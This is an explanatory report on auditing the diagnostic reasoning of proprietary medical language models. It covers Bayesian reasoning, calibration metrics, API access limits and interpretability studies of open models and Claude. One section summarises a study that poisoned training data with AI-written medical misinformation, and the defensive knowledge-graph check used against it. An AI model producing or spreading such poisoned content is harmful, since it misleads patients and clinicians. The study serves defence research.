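# Auditing the clinical reasoning of proprietary medical language models that give no explicit probabilities

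## What is missing when a diagnostic model gives no probabilities?

A medical language model is an AI system that takes a description of a patient in ordinary words and returns text, which often includes a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings). The most widely used models are proprietary. Their developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) private, and patients, clinicians and researchers can use the models only through an app or an application programming interface (API). Outsiders can check such a model only by black-box audit, which means submitting cases and studying the responses.

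The models' answers usually name diseases without giving a probability for each. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pneumonia, where a 20% probability and a 90% probability have very different implications for a clinician. A model that outputs only the word "pneumonia" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

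### Diagnosis as the revision of probabilities

Medical schools teach a formal version of diagnosis in which doctors start with a probability and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose 10% of the patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint have a certain disease. That 10% is the pretest probability. The clinic has a test with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning 90% of patients with the disease test positive, and a specificity of 80%, meaning 80% of patients without it test negative.

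Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 without the disease, 180 also test positive. So 90 of the 270 patients who test positive have the disease, which is a posttest probability of 33%. Even after a positive result on a test that most people would call good, a patient is more likely not to have the disease.

Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this arithmetic, and clinicians mostly use it in the form

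posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. For a positive result here it is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 0.5, or a probability of one third. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 and lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.4%. Each further finding multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, provided that the findings are independent of one another among patients with the disease and among patients without it (in real patients they often are not). The posterior is the probability distribution over all candidate diagnoses given all the evidence.

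The probability of disease matters because treatment depends on it. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two cut-offs for this probability. The physician should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold. The test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

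The test in the example shows where such cut-offs come from. Suppose the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is three times the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment then breaks even at a probability of 25%, because a one-in-four chance of three units of benefit equals a three-in-four chance of one unit of harm. A positive result raises the probability to 25% or more only if the pretest probability was at least about 7%, and a negative result lowers it below 25% only if the pretest probability was under about 73%. The physician should therefore test when the pretest probability is between about 7% and 73%. The patient who started at 10% is in this range and should be treated after a positive result (33%) but not after a negative one (1.4%). Pauker and Kassirer also count the risks of the test, which narrow the range from both ends.

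A physician can't tell from the words "possible pulmonary embolism" which side of any of these thresholds the patient is on. A recommendation from the model wouldn't fully replace the probability either, because physicians and health systems weigh the same benefits and harms differently and so set different thresholds.

### Programs that computed a posterior

Earlier diagnostic software did give probabilities. In the early 1970s the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built a program for acute abdominal pain. The commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes how the program used Bayes' rule to compute the probabilities of seven diseases from the history and examination findings that a clinician entered. In 1971 the Leeds team ran it alongside the surgeons on 304 patients. The program's top-ranked disease matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of them, against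 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each case. The team could also report that the program had given the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7%, which nobody could have calculated from its diagnoses alone. Eight of the failures were patients with conditions outside the seven, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and anyone who read the list of diseases could have predicted that the program would miss them.

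Hospitals that adopted the program later reported that initial diagnostic accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. But Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it right in 48% to 59% of them, compared with 56% to 62% for an amended version and 65% for the clinicians. Sutton concluded that systems of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. An explicit posterior can be wrong, but the older design offered a way to look for the fault, for example by comparing the disease frequencies in the program's tables with those of the local patients.

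QMR-DT, a research system from Stanford, applied the same idea to all of internal medicine. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 2013, the online edition of a 1990 conference paper) describes a network of 534 diseases and 4,040 findings joined by 40,740 links. Every number in the network had a known origin. The starting probability of each disease came from national data on about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. The strength of each link came from an older knowledge base in which experts had graded, from 1 to 5, how often a disease produces a finding. Randy Miller, one of the original developers, supplied the probabilities for these grades, such as 0.025 for grade 1, 0.50 for grade 3 and 0.985 for grade 5.

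The network combined the effects of a patient's diseases using a rule called noisy-OR, which treats a finding as absent only if every disease present independently fails to cause it. If one disease causes fever with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.2, a patient with both has a fever with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. Exact calculation over all combinations of 534 diseases would have taken more than 10<sup>144</sup> years, even on a hypothetical machine far faster than any that existed then, so Shwe and Cooper estimated the posterior by random simulation.

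One of the two test cases, from a published hospital case conference, had five diseases in the final diagnosis. The network gave a probability of 0.99 to one of them, a clot in the leg veins, and 0.80 to mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. It gave only 0.00066 to secondary pulmonary hypertension, which the patient had, and 0.99 to the primary form. A reader can see that the network had no links between diseases, which likely contributed to the mistake, because mitral stenosis is a common cause of the secondary form but could not raise its probability. A reader can also see that starting probabilities from hospital inpatients would be misleading in a family doctor's office, and could replace them.

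### How a language model arrives at a diagnosis

A language model has no such parts. Developers train it on a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can plausibly continue a textbook chapter or a case report, and its weights reflect much of medicine. Developers then train the model further to give useful answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company draws on more than 260 physicians for health questions, and that they had reviewed over 700,000 example responses by June 2026.

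The model answers a question one token at a time. At each step, it computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. Current reasoning models first generate internal working, which OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes as reasoning tokens, and then the answer that the user sees.

The probabilities in this process are assigned to pieces of text and depend on phrasing as well as medicine. Gao and colleagues note that language models are not designed as classifiers that output a distribution over outcomes. An auditor cannot look up or correct a model's figure for how common pulmonary embolism is, or its likelihood ratio for a swollen leg, because neither is stored as a separate entry. Whatever the model learned about them in training is spread across its weights along with everything else it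 learned. A good model will write out a Bayesian calculation if asked, but unless it has retrieved the figures from a source, they are generated text like the rest of the answer, and there is no stored table to check them against.

### Systems in use in December 2026, and what outsiders can see

OpenAI has the largest known audience. More than 300 million people a week ask its chatbot ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In July the company opened a feature that lets users in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* describes the feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This stated purpose also affects how regulators classify such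 software.

OpenAI's approach to professionals is different. ChatGPT for Clinicians is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists "reasoning through differentials" among its common uses, but leaves clinicians responsible for every decision. Hospitals and other organisations can buy ChatGPT for Healthcare. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that in November OpenAI added agents that operate electronic health records by clicking and typing, and more than 20 plugins, including the clinical reference tool UpToDate Expert AI and one from the telehealth company K Health. Anthropic entered the same market in January 2026 with Claude for Healthcare. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, reports that the launch included a partnership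 with the startup HealthEx that lets patients ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude about their own records. These products are only part of the market, which changes from month to month.

How much an auditor can learn about any of these depends on the level of access. The lowest level is text alone, which everyone with an account has. With it, an auditor can ask the model to state its confidence, repeat a case many times, or change one finding and see whether the diagnosis changes.

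Token probabilities are the next step up, but OpenAI now limits access to them. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove any request for token probabilities when a model's reasoning is on. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so an auditor gets no token probabilities from them. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do have an off setting, but Pennic reports that OpenAI evaluated both Astra and Luna for healthcare work at maximum reasoning effort. Token probabilities from Luna with reasoning off would therefore describe a different configuration from the one that physicians rated. With reasoning on, developers also lose the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. OpenAI has since made GPT-6.2 Astra its default recommendation for most reasoning work, so an auditor needs to check the parameters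 again for each new model.

The reasoning text is a third kind of evidence, but outsiders get it only in processed form. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's hosted models do not offer the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes on the way to its answer. Developers can request a summary, but summaries have been unreliable. In the OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer reported that one of the summary settings had stopped returning anything, and the reply conceded that the documentation was inconsistent.

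White-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activations, gives researchers the most information. They can read the raw reasoning and the numbers inside the network as it processes a case. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained a separate classifier on the internal representations of two models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, to estimate the probability of sepsis. They could do this because both models' developers had published the weights. OpenAI has also published the weights of its gpt-oss models, but a finding about an open model is only a hypothesis about the proprietary model used in a clinic.

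### Whether the answer, the uncertainty and the reasoning are right

An audit can check whether the model's answer is right, using cases with a known diagnosis or experts to judge the output. Developers publish most on this question. Pennic reports that physicians rated GPT-6 Astra's work clinically safe in 99% of 325 reviewed tasks. These tasks came from a simulated health-record inbox, such as drafting dosing instructions for a child with a fracture, so the result is little evidence of how well the model diagnoses. In OpenAI's June 2026 evaluation, physicians compared model answers with answers by other physicians across 3,500 reviewed responses, and the model's answers did better. Neither result helps a clinician decide how far to trust the model's answer about a particular patient.

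To check whether a model's uncertainty is right, an auditor needs a confidence score for each answer as well as the correct diagnosis. Suppose three models give the same diagnoses for ten patients, and five of the diagnoses are correct. Model A assigns 80% confidence to five answers, four of which are correct, and 20% to the other five, one of which is correct. Model B sorts the answers into the same two groups but assigns them 95% and 45%. Model C assigns 50% to every answer.

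| | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (80% / 20%) | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Model B (95% / 45%) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model C (50% throughout) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Model A is calibrated because 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this agreement. To calculate it, an auditor groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Model B is off by 15 points in one group and 25 in the other, which averages to 20 points, or 0.20. In a real audit, the result depends on how the auditor draws the groups, and with only five answers in a group, a 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

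Discrimination is how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. For model A, the correct answer scores higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8 and scores lower in 1, so the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. Model B ranks the answers identically, so its AUROC is also 0.80. Model C can't rank them at all, which is equivalent to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5.

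The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Eight of model A's answers contribute 0.04 each and two contribute 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16.

A calibration error of zero is weak evidence by itself. Model C achieves it by giving every patient the average probability, which is useless for telling patients apart. Model B does distinguish between patients, but its probabilities are inaccurate. It gives the five patients in its lower group a probability of 45%, although only one of them has the disease that the model named. With the 25% treatment threshold from the earlier example, a physician who believed model B would treat all five, while the same physician using model A would see a probability of 20% and not treat them.

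A model's reasoning can be unsound even when its answer is correct and its confidence is appropriate. Suppose a model repeatedly diagnoses heart failure correctly because the patients' notes already list a diuretic, but its explanations cite swollen ankles and breathlessness. Those explanations might satisfy a cardiologist, but the model would be copying an earlier doctor's conclusion and could fail on the first patient whom nobody has treated yet. So the auditor has to ask both whether the written reasoning is good medicine and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Deleting the diuretic from the note and running the case again can expose the shortcut and requires only text access, whereas reading the explanation more closely won't show whether it is faithful.

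## How is clinical knowledge held in a model's weights?

Much of the early evidence that a general language model can hold a large amount of medical knowledge came from exams. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM, a version trained further to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Guessing would have scored 25%, and the best earlier model had scored 50.3%, though later models do much better than Flan-PaLM. Memorised exam questions could have produced a high score, so the team searched PaLM's training text for them and found minimal overlap.

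The team also asked nine clinicians to rate written answers to 140 questions from members of the public, with one clinician per answer. The clinicians judged that 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus. Singhal and colleagues then tuned the model on a few example answers to make Med-PaLM, and the figure rose to 92.6%, compared with 92.9% for answers written by other clinicians. The share of answers with evidence of correct medical recall rose from 76.3% to 95.4%. A few examples can't teach a model much medicine, so Flan-PaLM probably had most of this knowledge already, and the tuning changed how the model expressed it. But the raters found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's and 1.4% of the clinicians'.

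An exam score shows that a model has clinical knowledge but not what form that knowledge takes. The model might pick the right option because certain phrases often appear in print with a disease, or because its weights contain something like QMR-DT's network linking diseases to findings. Two models that differ in this way could earn the same score but fail on different patients.

An outsider can learn a little about how a model holds clinical knowledge by asking it which variables cause which. In *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*, Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this with six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and compared the answers with causal diagrams drawn by specialists. One diagram covered complications of first pregnancies, and the other covered brain injury in children on a heart-lung machine. When the team asked about two variables at a time,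 the models often answered that each caused the other. On the brain injury questions, LLaMA's answers produced 46 causal links, and the team had to delete 20 of them to remove loops. Claude's answers produced only four links, with no loops.

The models did better when the prompt listed all the variables together and asked for an explanation of each link. For the pregnancies, their diagrams then needed between 16 and 32 corrections to match the specialists', compared with between 23 and 45 before. Standard algorithms using data from 3,856 patients produced diagrams that needed about 32 to 34. Mathur and colleagues conclude that language models are useful as approximate sources of medical knowledge but unreliable as exact ones. Their experiment is weak evidence for their further claim that such models cannot reason, because the two-variable prompt demanded a one-word answer, which left no room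 for intermediate steps, and the six models they tested predate today's reasoning models.

### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

Researchers with white-box access can look for the knowledge directly. A language model processes text in successive stages of calculation called layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input, so researchers can use them to see what the weights do with a particular patient's note.

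The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers run many labelled notes through the model, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a weighted sum

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

that is high for notes with a certain label, such as heart disease, and low for the rest. If the score also separates notes that the researchers held back, the activations contain the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. But the later layers may ignore that information, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses it.

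A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into parts without needing labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the activations, and each *z* is the strength of that pattern for the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero. For example, one dictionary for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights has 65,536 entries, of which 100 are active at a time. Researchers call the entries features and name them by reading the passages that activate them most. Some features match a recognisable idea, such as a disease. However, the names are human judgements, and two dictionaries trained on the same data can contain different features.

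Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* sets the size of the change, and letting the model finish its calculation. A positive *α* strengthens the direction (often called steering) and a negative one suppresses it. If the output changes as expected from the direction's label, and changes of the same size in other directions don't have this effect, the direction probably helps produce the answer.

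### Disease categories in open models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, applied all of these tools to eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. Professional coders assign billing codes from the ICD-9 classification to each hospital stay, and the team used the main code to sort 8,617 summaries into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They searched for features in half of the summaries and tested them on the other half.

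The best single feature for a chapter separated its notes from all the others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in Gemma. Probes that used all the activations at a layer reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so a single feature captured most of what a probe could detect. The features also responded to more than disease names. Of the ten best features for each chapter, a bare label such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated only two or three in the Qwen models, and notes from the neighbouring chapter activated fewer than one on average.

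The team then tested whether the models use these directions. They asked each model to pick the right chapter for a note from 17 lettered options, and added the chapter's direction to the activations just before the answer. For comparison, they tried random directions, the directions of other chapters, and the direction that most directly raises the probability of the answer's letter. They also shuffled the labels and repeated the search to check whether it would find a useful direction even without real diagnoses. The effect varied between models, as the results for five of them show.

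| Model | Probability of the correct letter before steering | Change with the chapter's direction | Change with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | −0.017 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 0.496 | +0.019 | −0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.006 | +0.009 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that both model families use the directions. The evidence is good for Qwen but patchy for Gemma, where random directions did at least as well in two of the Gemma models. The team suggests that MedGemma-4B's result may reflect its dictionary, which they took from its parent model.

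The task was also easier than diagnosis. Doctors write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, and the summaries given to the models still included the section that states the discharge diagnosis. A model could pick the chapter by recognising that statement, without reasoning from the symptoms. The printed prompt also pairs the chapter names with the wrong codes from the seventh option on. For example, it gives "sense organs" the range 390–459, which in ICD-9 covers circulatory disease. The models therefore had to choose among options whose names and codes didn't match, which makes the starting probabilities hard to interpret.

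In a more realistic test, three models wrote out a diagnosis in their own words for 1,624 notes while the push stayed active. Pushing along the right chapter's direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, and pushing along the wrong chapter's direction made the diagnoses less accurate.

II-Medical-8B's activations held information that its answers did not show. The model gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and was right only 6.2% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Yet its activations separated the chapters more clearly than those of any other model in the study, and steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135. An auditor who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model held no information about which organ system was involved.

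Finally, the team tested whether the directions were related to answer quality as clinicians judge it. Qwen3.5-27B answered 38 orthopaedic questions under three different role instructions, and a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing which instruction had produced each one. Before seeing any ratings, the researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal activity. Excluding ties, the prediction matched 55.7% of the judgements, which is consistent with chance. Agreement rose to 66% in the half of the judgements where the activity differed most between the two answers, and to 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter. These results are encouraging, but the study was very small, its questions came from a single specialty, and the 50 judgements are not independent because both raters judged the same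 pairs.

### Where in the network the knowledge sits

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) tried to locate medical knowledge by layer in five open models. They looked at how activations cluster, measured how sensitive the output is to each layer's weights, removed layers one at a time to see how much the answers deteriorated, and swapped a layer's output for the output from a different prompt. In Llama3.3-70B, the signals for a patient's age peaked in layers 0 to 5, those for symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and those for drugs in layers 15 to 45. For diseases, the methods pointed to either layers 0 to 5 or layers 27 to 37.

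These maps are rough. For three of the methods, the researchers marked the layers that scored in the top quarter, so the map would highlight some layers even if the knowledge were spread almost evenly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did find that chapters were about equally easy to read at every depth, but steering the Qwen models worked best about 60% to 85% of the way through. The most useful layers therefore depend on whether a researcher wants to read the knowledge or change it.

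In the maps, drugs mostly clustered by medical specialty rather than by how they act in the body. At one layer of Llama3.3-70B, the representation of age changed abruptly between 17 and 18, probably because people write about adults and minors differently. Both patterns make sense for a model that learned medicine from text.

### A diagnosis traced inside Claude

All of this evidence comes from open models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of a proprietary model's internals. In it, Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's calculations using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features fed into which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model,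 they checked it by suppressing the same features in Claude itself.

In the main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

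The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Claude wrote anything. In the graph, their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, then blood pressure, with weaker contributions from the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause pain in that part of the abdomen, were active too. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two in Claude's likely answers.

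Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for other signs of preeclampsia weakened, and Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that a candidate diagnosis Claude had not written helped determine its question, and that a second candidate was available when the researchers suppressed the first.

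Their other examples were less clear-cut. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for a bleed around the brain led Claude to ask about neck stiffness, but features for meningitis, which was not a particularly likely diagnosis, were also active. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which can help distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. The man's symptoms provided input to the heart failure features, but only weak input to the coronary disease features. The researchers could not tell whether Claude was weighing how much more likely chest pain is in one disease than in the other, the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses.

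They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those capture a small fraction of what the model does. They also found that Claude seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that language models typically produce answers through several overlapping mechanisms of uneven reliability. If so, a mechanism may matter even when suppressing it changes nothing, because another may compensate.

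Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024 and, unlike current reasoning models, didn't write out long reasoning before giving these answers. The preeclampsia case shows what was possible in one model on a textbook patient, but it doesn't establish how current models diagnose.

### Why a feature's strength is not a posterior

An auditor can't read a model's probabilities off the strengths of its features. Strengths of 0.8 for preeclampsia and 0.2 for gallbladder disease, for example, would not mean probabilities of 80% and 20%. Posterior probabilities for competing diagnoses add up to one, so raising one lowers the rest, but the strengths of the features for two diseases can rise together.

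Their scale is also arbitrary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the typical difference between chapters was 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it and 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base at the layers they steered, but this doesn't mean Gemma is 37 times more certain. Within Qwen3-8B-Base, the activity along a chapter's direction grew 130-fold from the first layer to the last, even though the patient's disease was the same.

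An active feature also doesn't always mean that the disease is likely. Some of Claude's preeclampsia features respond to any text that discusses the condition, which could include a note that rules it out. Distances between a model's activations don't track severity in any simple way either. Marinescu and colleagues gave Llama3.3-70B descriptions of Parkinson's disease from healthy to terminal, and at most layers a late stage lay closer to the healthy state than earlier stages did. They measured this on a simplified projection of the activations, which can distort distances, but the result is a reason not to treat such distances as a clinical scale.

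Researchers can turn activations into probabilities by fitting a probe to patients with known diagnoses, but the probabilities depend on which patients they chose. Suppose half the patients in the training data have the disease, and a well-calibrated probe gives a new patient 80%. The findings have raised the odds from 1 to 4, so their likelihood ratio is 4. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same findings give odds of 0.11 × 4 = 0.44, or a probability of 31%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped each chapter at 1,000 notes, so the disease frequencies in their data differ from the hospital's. This doesn't affect their AUROC values, which measure ranking, but anyone using a probability from their probes would need to correct it first.

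Such a probability is also an output of the probe. Gao and colleagues trained a sepsis classifier on the activations of open models. The classifier may be well calibrated even if a model's written diagnosis does not depend on the information the classifier uses.

### How training text shapes the knowledge

Training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. A claim that appears often in the training data affects the weights more than one that appears rarely. This affects diagnosis because authors don't write about diseases in proportion to how common they are. A rare disease that generates many case reports may be better represented than an everyday complaint. The training text also dates from before the model was built, and Singhal and colleagues point out that their models could reflect the scientific consensus of the past.

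Alber and colleagues tested how little false training text it takes to make a language model's output more harmful. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises their *Nature Medicine* study for clinicians. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours and put some of them into The Pile, a common training collection that also contains reputable medical literature. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content from the resulting model by 4.8%.

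The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models performed as well as before on standard benchmarks. This seriously limits the value of exam scores as safety evidence, because a benchmark samples a few thousand facts and a model can be wrong about a topic it barely covers. A developer that collects text from the web will also pick up ordinary misinformation, even if nobody plants it deliberately. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon on the team, told NYU Langone that language models rely heavily on unverified training data.

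As a partial defence, Alber and colleagues also checked the models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and about four in five of the responses it flagged were harmful. It uses only the model's text, so a hospital could run a similar check on a proprietary model.

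### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue against relying on outputs alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the argument to medicine. They hold that an auditor who finds a failure needs the model's internals to identify its cause, and that anyone who uses a language model as a medical device should evaluate its internals as well as its text. Their best example is II-Medical-8B, where lost knowledge and a broken answer format look identical from outside but need different repairs.

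Queloz and Beckmann reject the opposite view, that testing the outputs thoroughly is enough because the outputs are what reach the patient. They observe that people act on this view more often than they defend it in print. They argue that a model can score 95% on a diagnostic benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts. A doctor with a puzzling patient also can't look up how the model did on similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She needs to know whether the process that produced the answer is sound.

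This objection is strong against trusting average accuracy but weaker against black-box tests that target the case at hand. An auditor could remove the pregnancy from the preeclampsia prompt and see whether Claude still asks about visual disturbances. If Claude stops asking, the answer depends on the pregnancy, which is much of what a doctor wants to know, though the test wouldn't reveal the internal steps that connect the two. If white-box methods explain only about a quarter of prompts, even when used by the developer's own specialists, a doctor who waited for an internal explanation would usually not get one.

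Black-box testing misses failures that nobody thinks to test for. If a model were trained on poisoned text about a single vaccine, the resulting flaw would go unnoticed until someone asked about that vaccine. Internal access might reveal it sooner, but none of these studies shows an auditor finding an unknown medical flaw that way.

Outsiders can't run these internal tests on the proprietary models now in clinics, and when a developer publishes results from such tests, the developer has chosen the cases. A hospital or regulator could require an independent team to run the tests as a condition of use.

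## Do token probabilities or stated confidence measure diagnostic uncertainty?

An outsider can estimate a model's uncertainty from its token probabilities, if the developer releases them, or by asking the model how sure it is. Either measure can help sort right answers from wrong ones in some settings, but neither has proved a reliable substitute for the probability that a patient has a disease.

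### Why a token's probability differs from a disease's

Suppose a model about to name a diagnosis assigns 30% to "pulmonary" as the next token, 25% to "heart", 20% to "myocardial" and 10% to "MI". The most probable token begins "pulmonary embolism", but the other three can all begin a name for a heart attack, and together they have 55%. An auditor could add up the probabilities of the synonyms, but "heart" might also begin "heart failure", so the auditor would need the probabilities of the following words too.

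Averaging token probabilities can make a model look too confident in a diagnosis with a long name. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The model's uncertainty was high at the first token, "Ant", but the rest of the name was highly predictable after that. The average probability of the five tokens was 0.754, which looks fairly confident. A first token at 0.10 and four more at 0.92 would give about the same average, but the probability of the whole name (the product of the five) would be only 7%.

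Published case reports over-represent rare diseases, and even a perfect predictor of text would reproduce that bias. Suppose a rare tumour explains 1 in 1,000 cases of a complaint in a clinic but 1 in 10 of the published reports. A model that learned the second figure accurately would overestimate the tumour's frequency in the clinic by a factor of 100.

Developers also change the probabilities after the first stage of training. In that stage, a model scores best when its probabilities match the true frequency of each next token, which favours calibration, at least for text. Later training rewards whole answers that people or scoring programs rate highly. A model that gives the top-rated answer 99% of the time receives more reward than one that gives it 70% of the time, even if 70% better reflects the evidence. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier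 work in which token probabilities became less reliable after this kind of training.

Reasoning models add a further complication, because they write a chain of thought before the answer. The probability that such a model gives a certain diagnosis is

P(diagnosis | case) = Σ P(chain | case) × P(diagnosis | case, chain),

where the sum covers every chain that the model could write. The token probability at the end of one run is only the last factor, for one chain. Suppose six chains in ten conclude that the patient has a pulmonary embolism and four conclude that it is pneumonia. By the time the model writes its answer, the text already contains the conclusion, so the answer might have a token probability of 99% in every run. The 60–40 split would be invisible in any one of them.

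Current models do vary between repeated runs. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 each of 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times. Agreement between the runs was about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Both measures on 660 hospital patients

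Gao and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on data from 660 patients at a large American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. They obtained token probabilities by asking whether the patient had the disease, with A for yes and B for no, and rescaling the scores of the two letters to add up to one. They obtained stated confidence by asking how likely the disease was and recording the percentage in the reply.

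The average AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated confidence, so neither separated patients with a disease from those without it. The token probabilities hardly varied, with all of them between 0.323 and 0.337.

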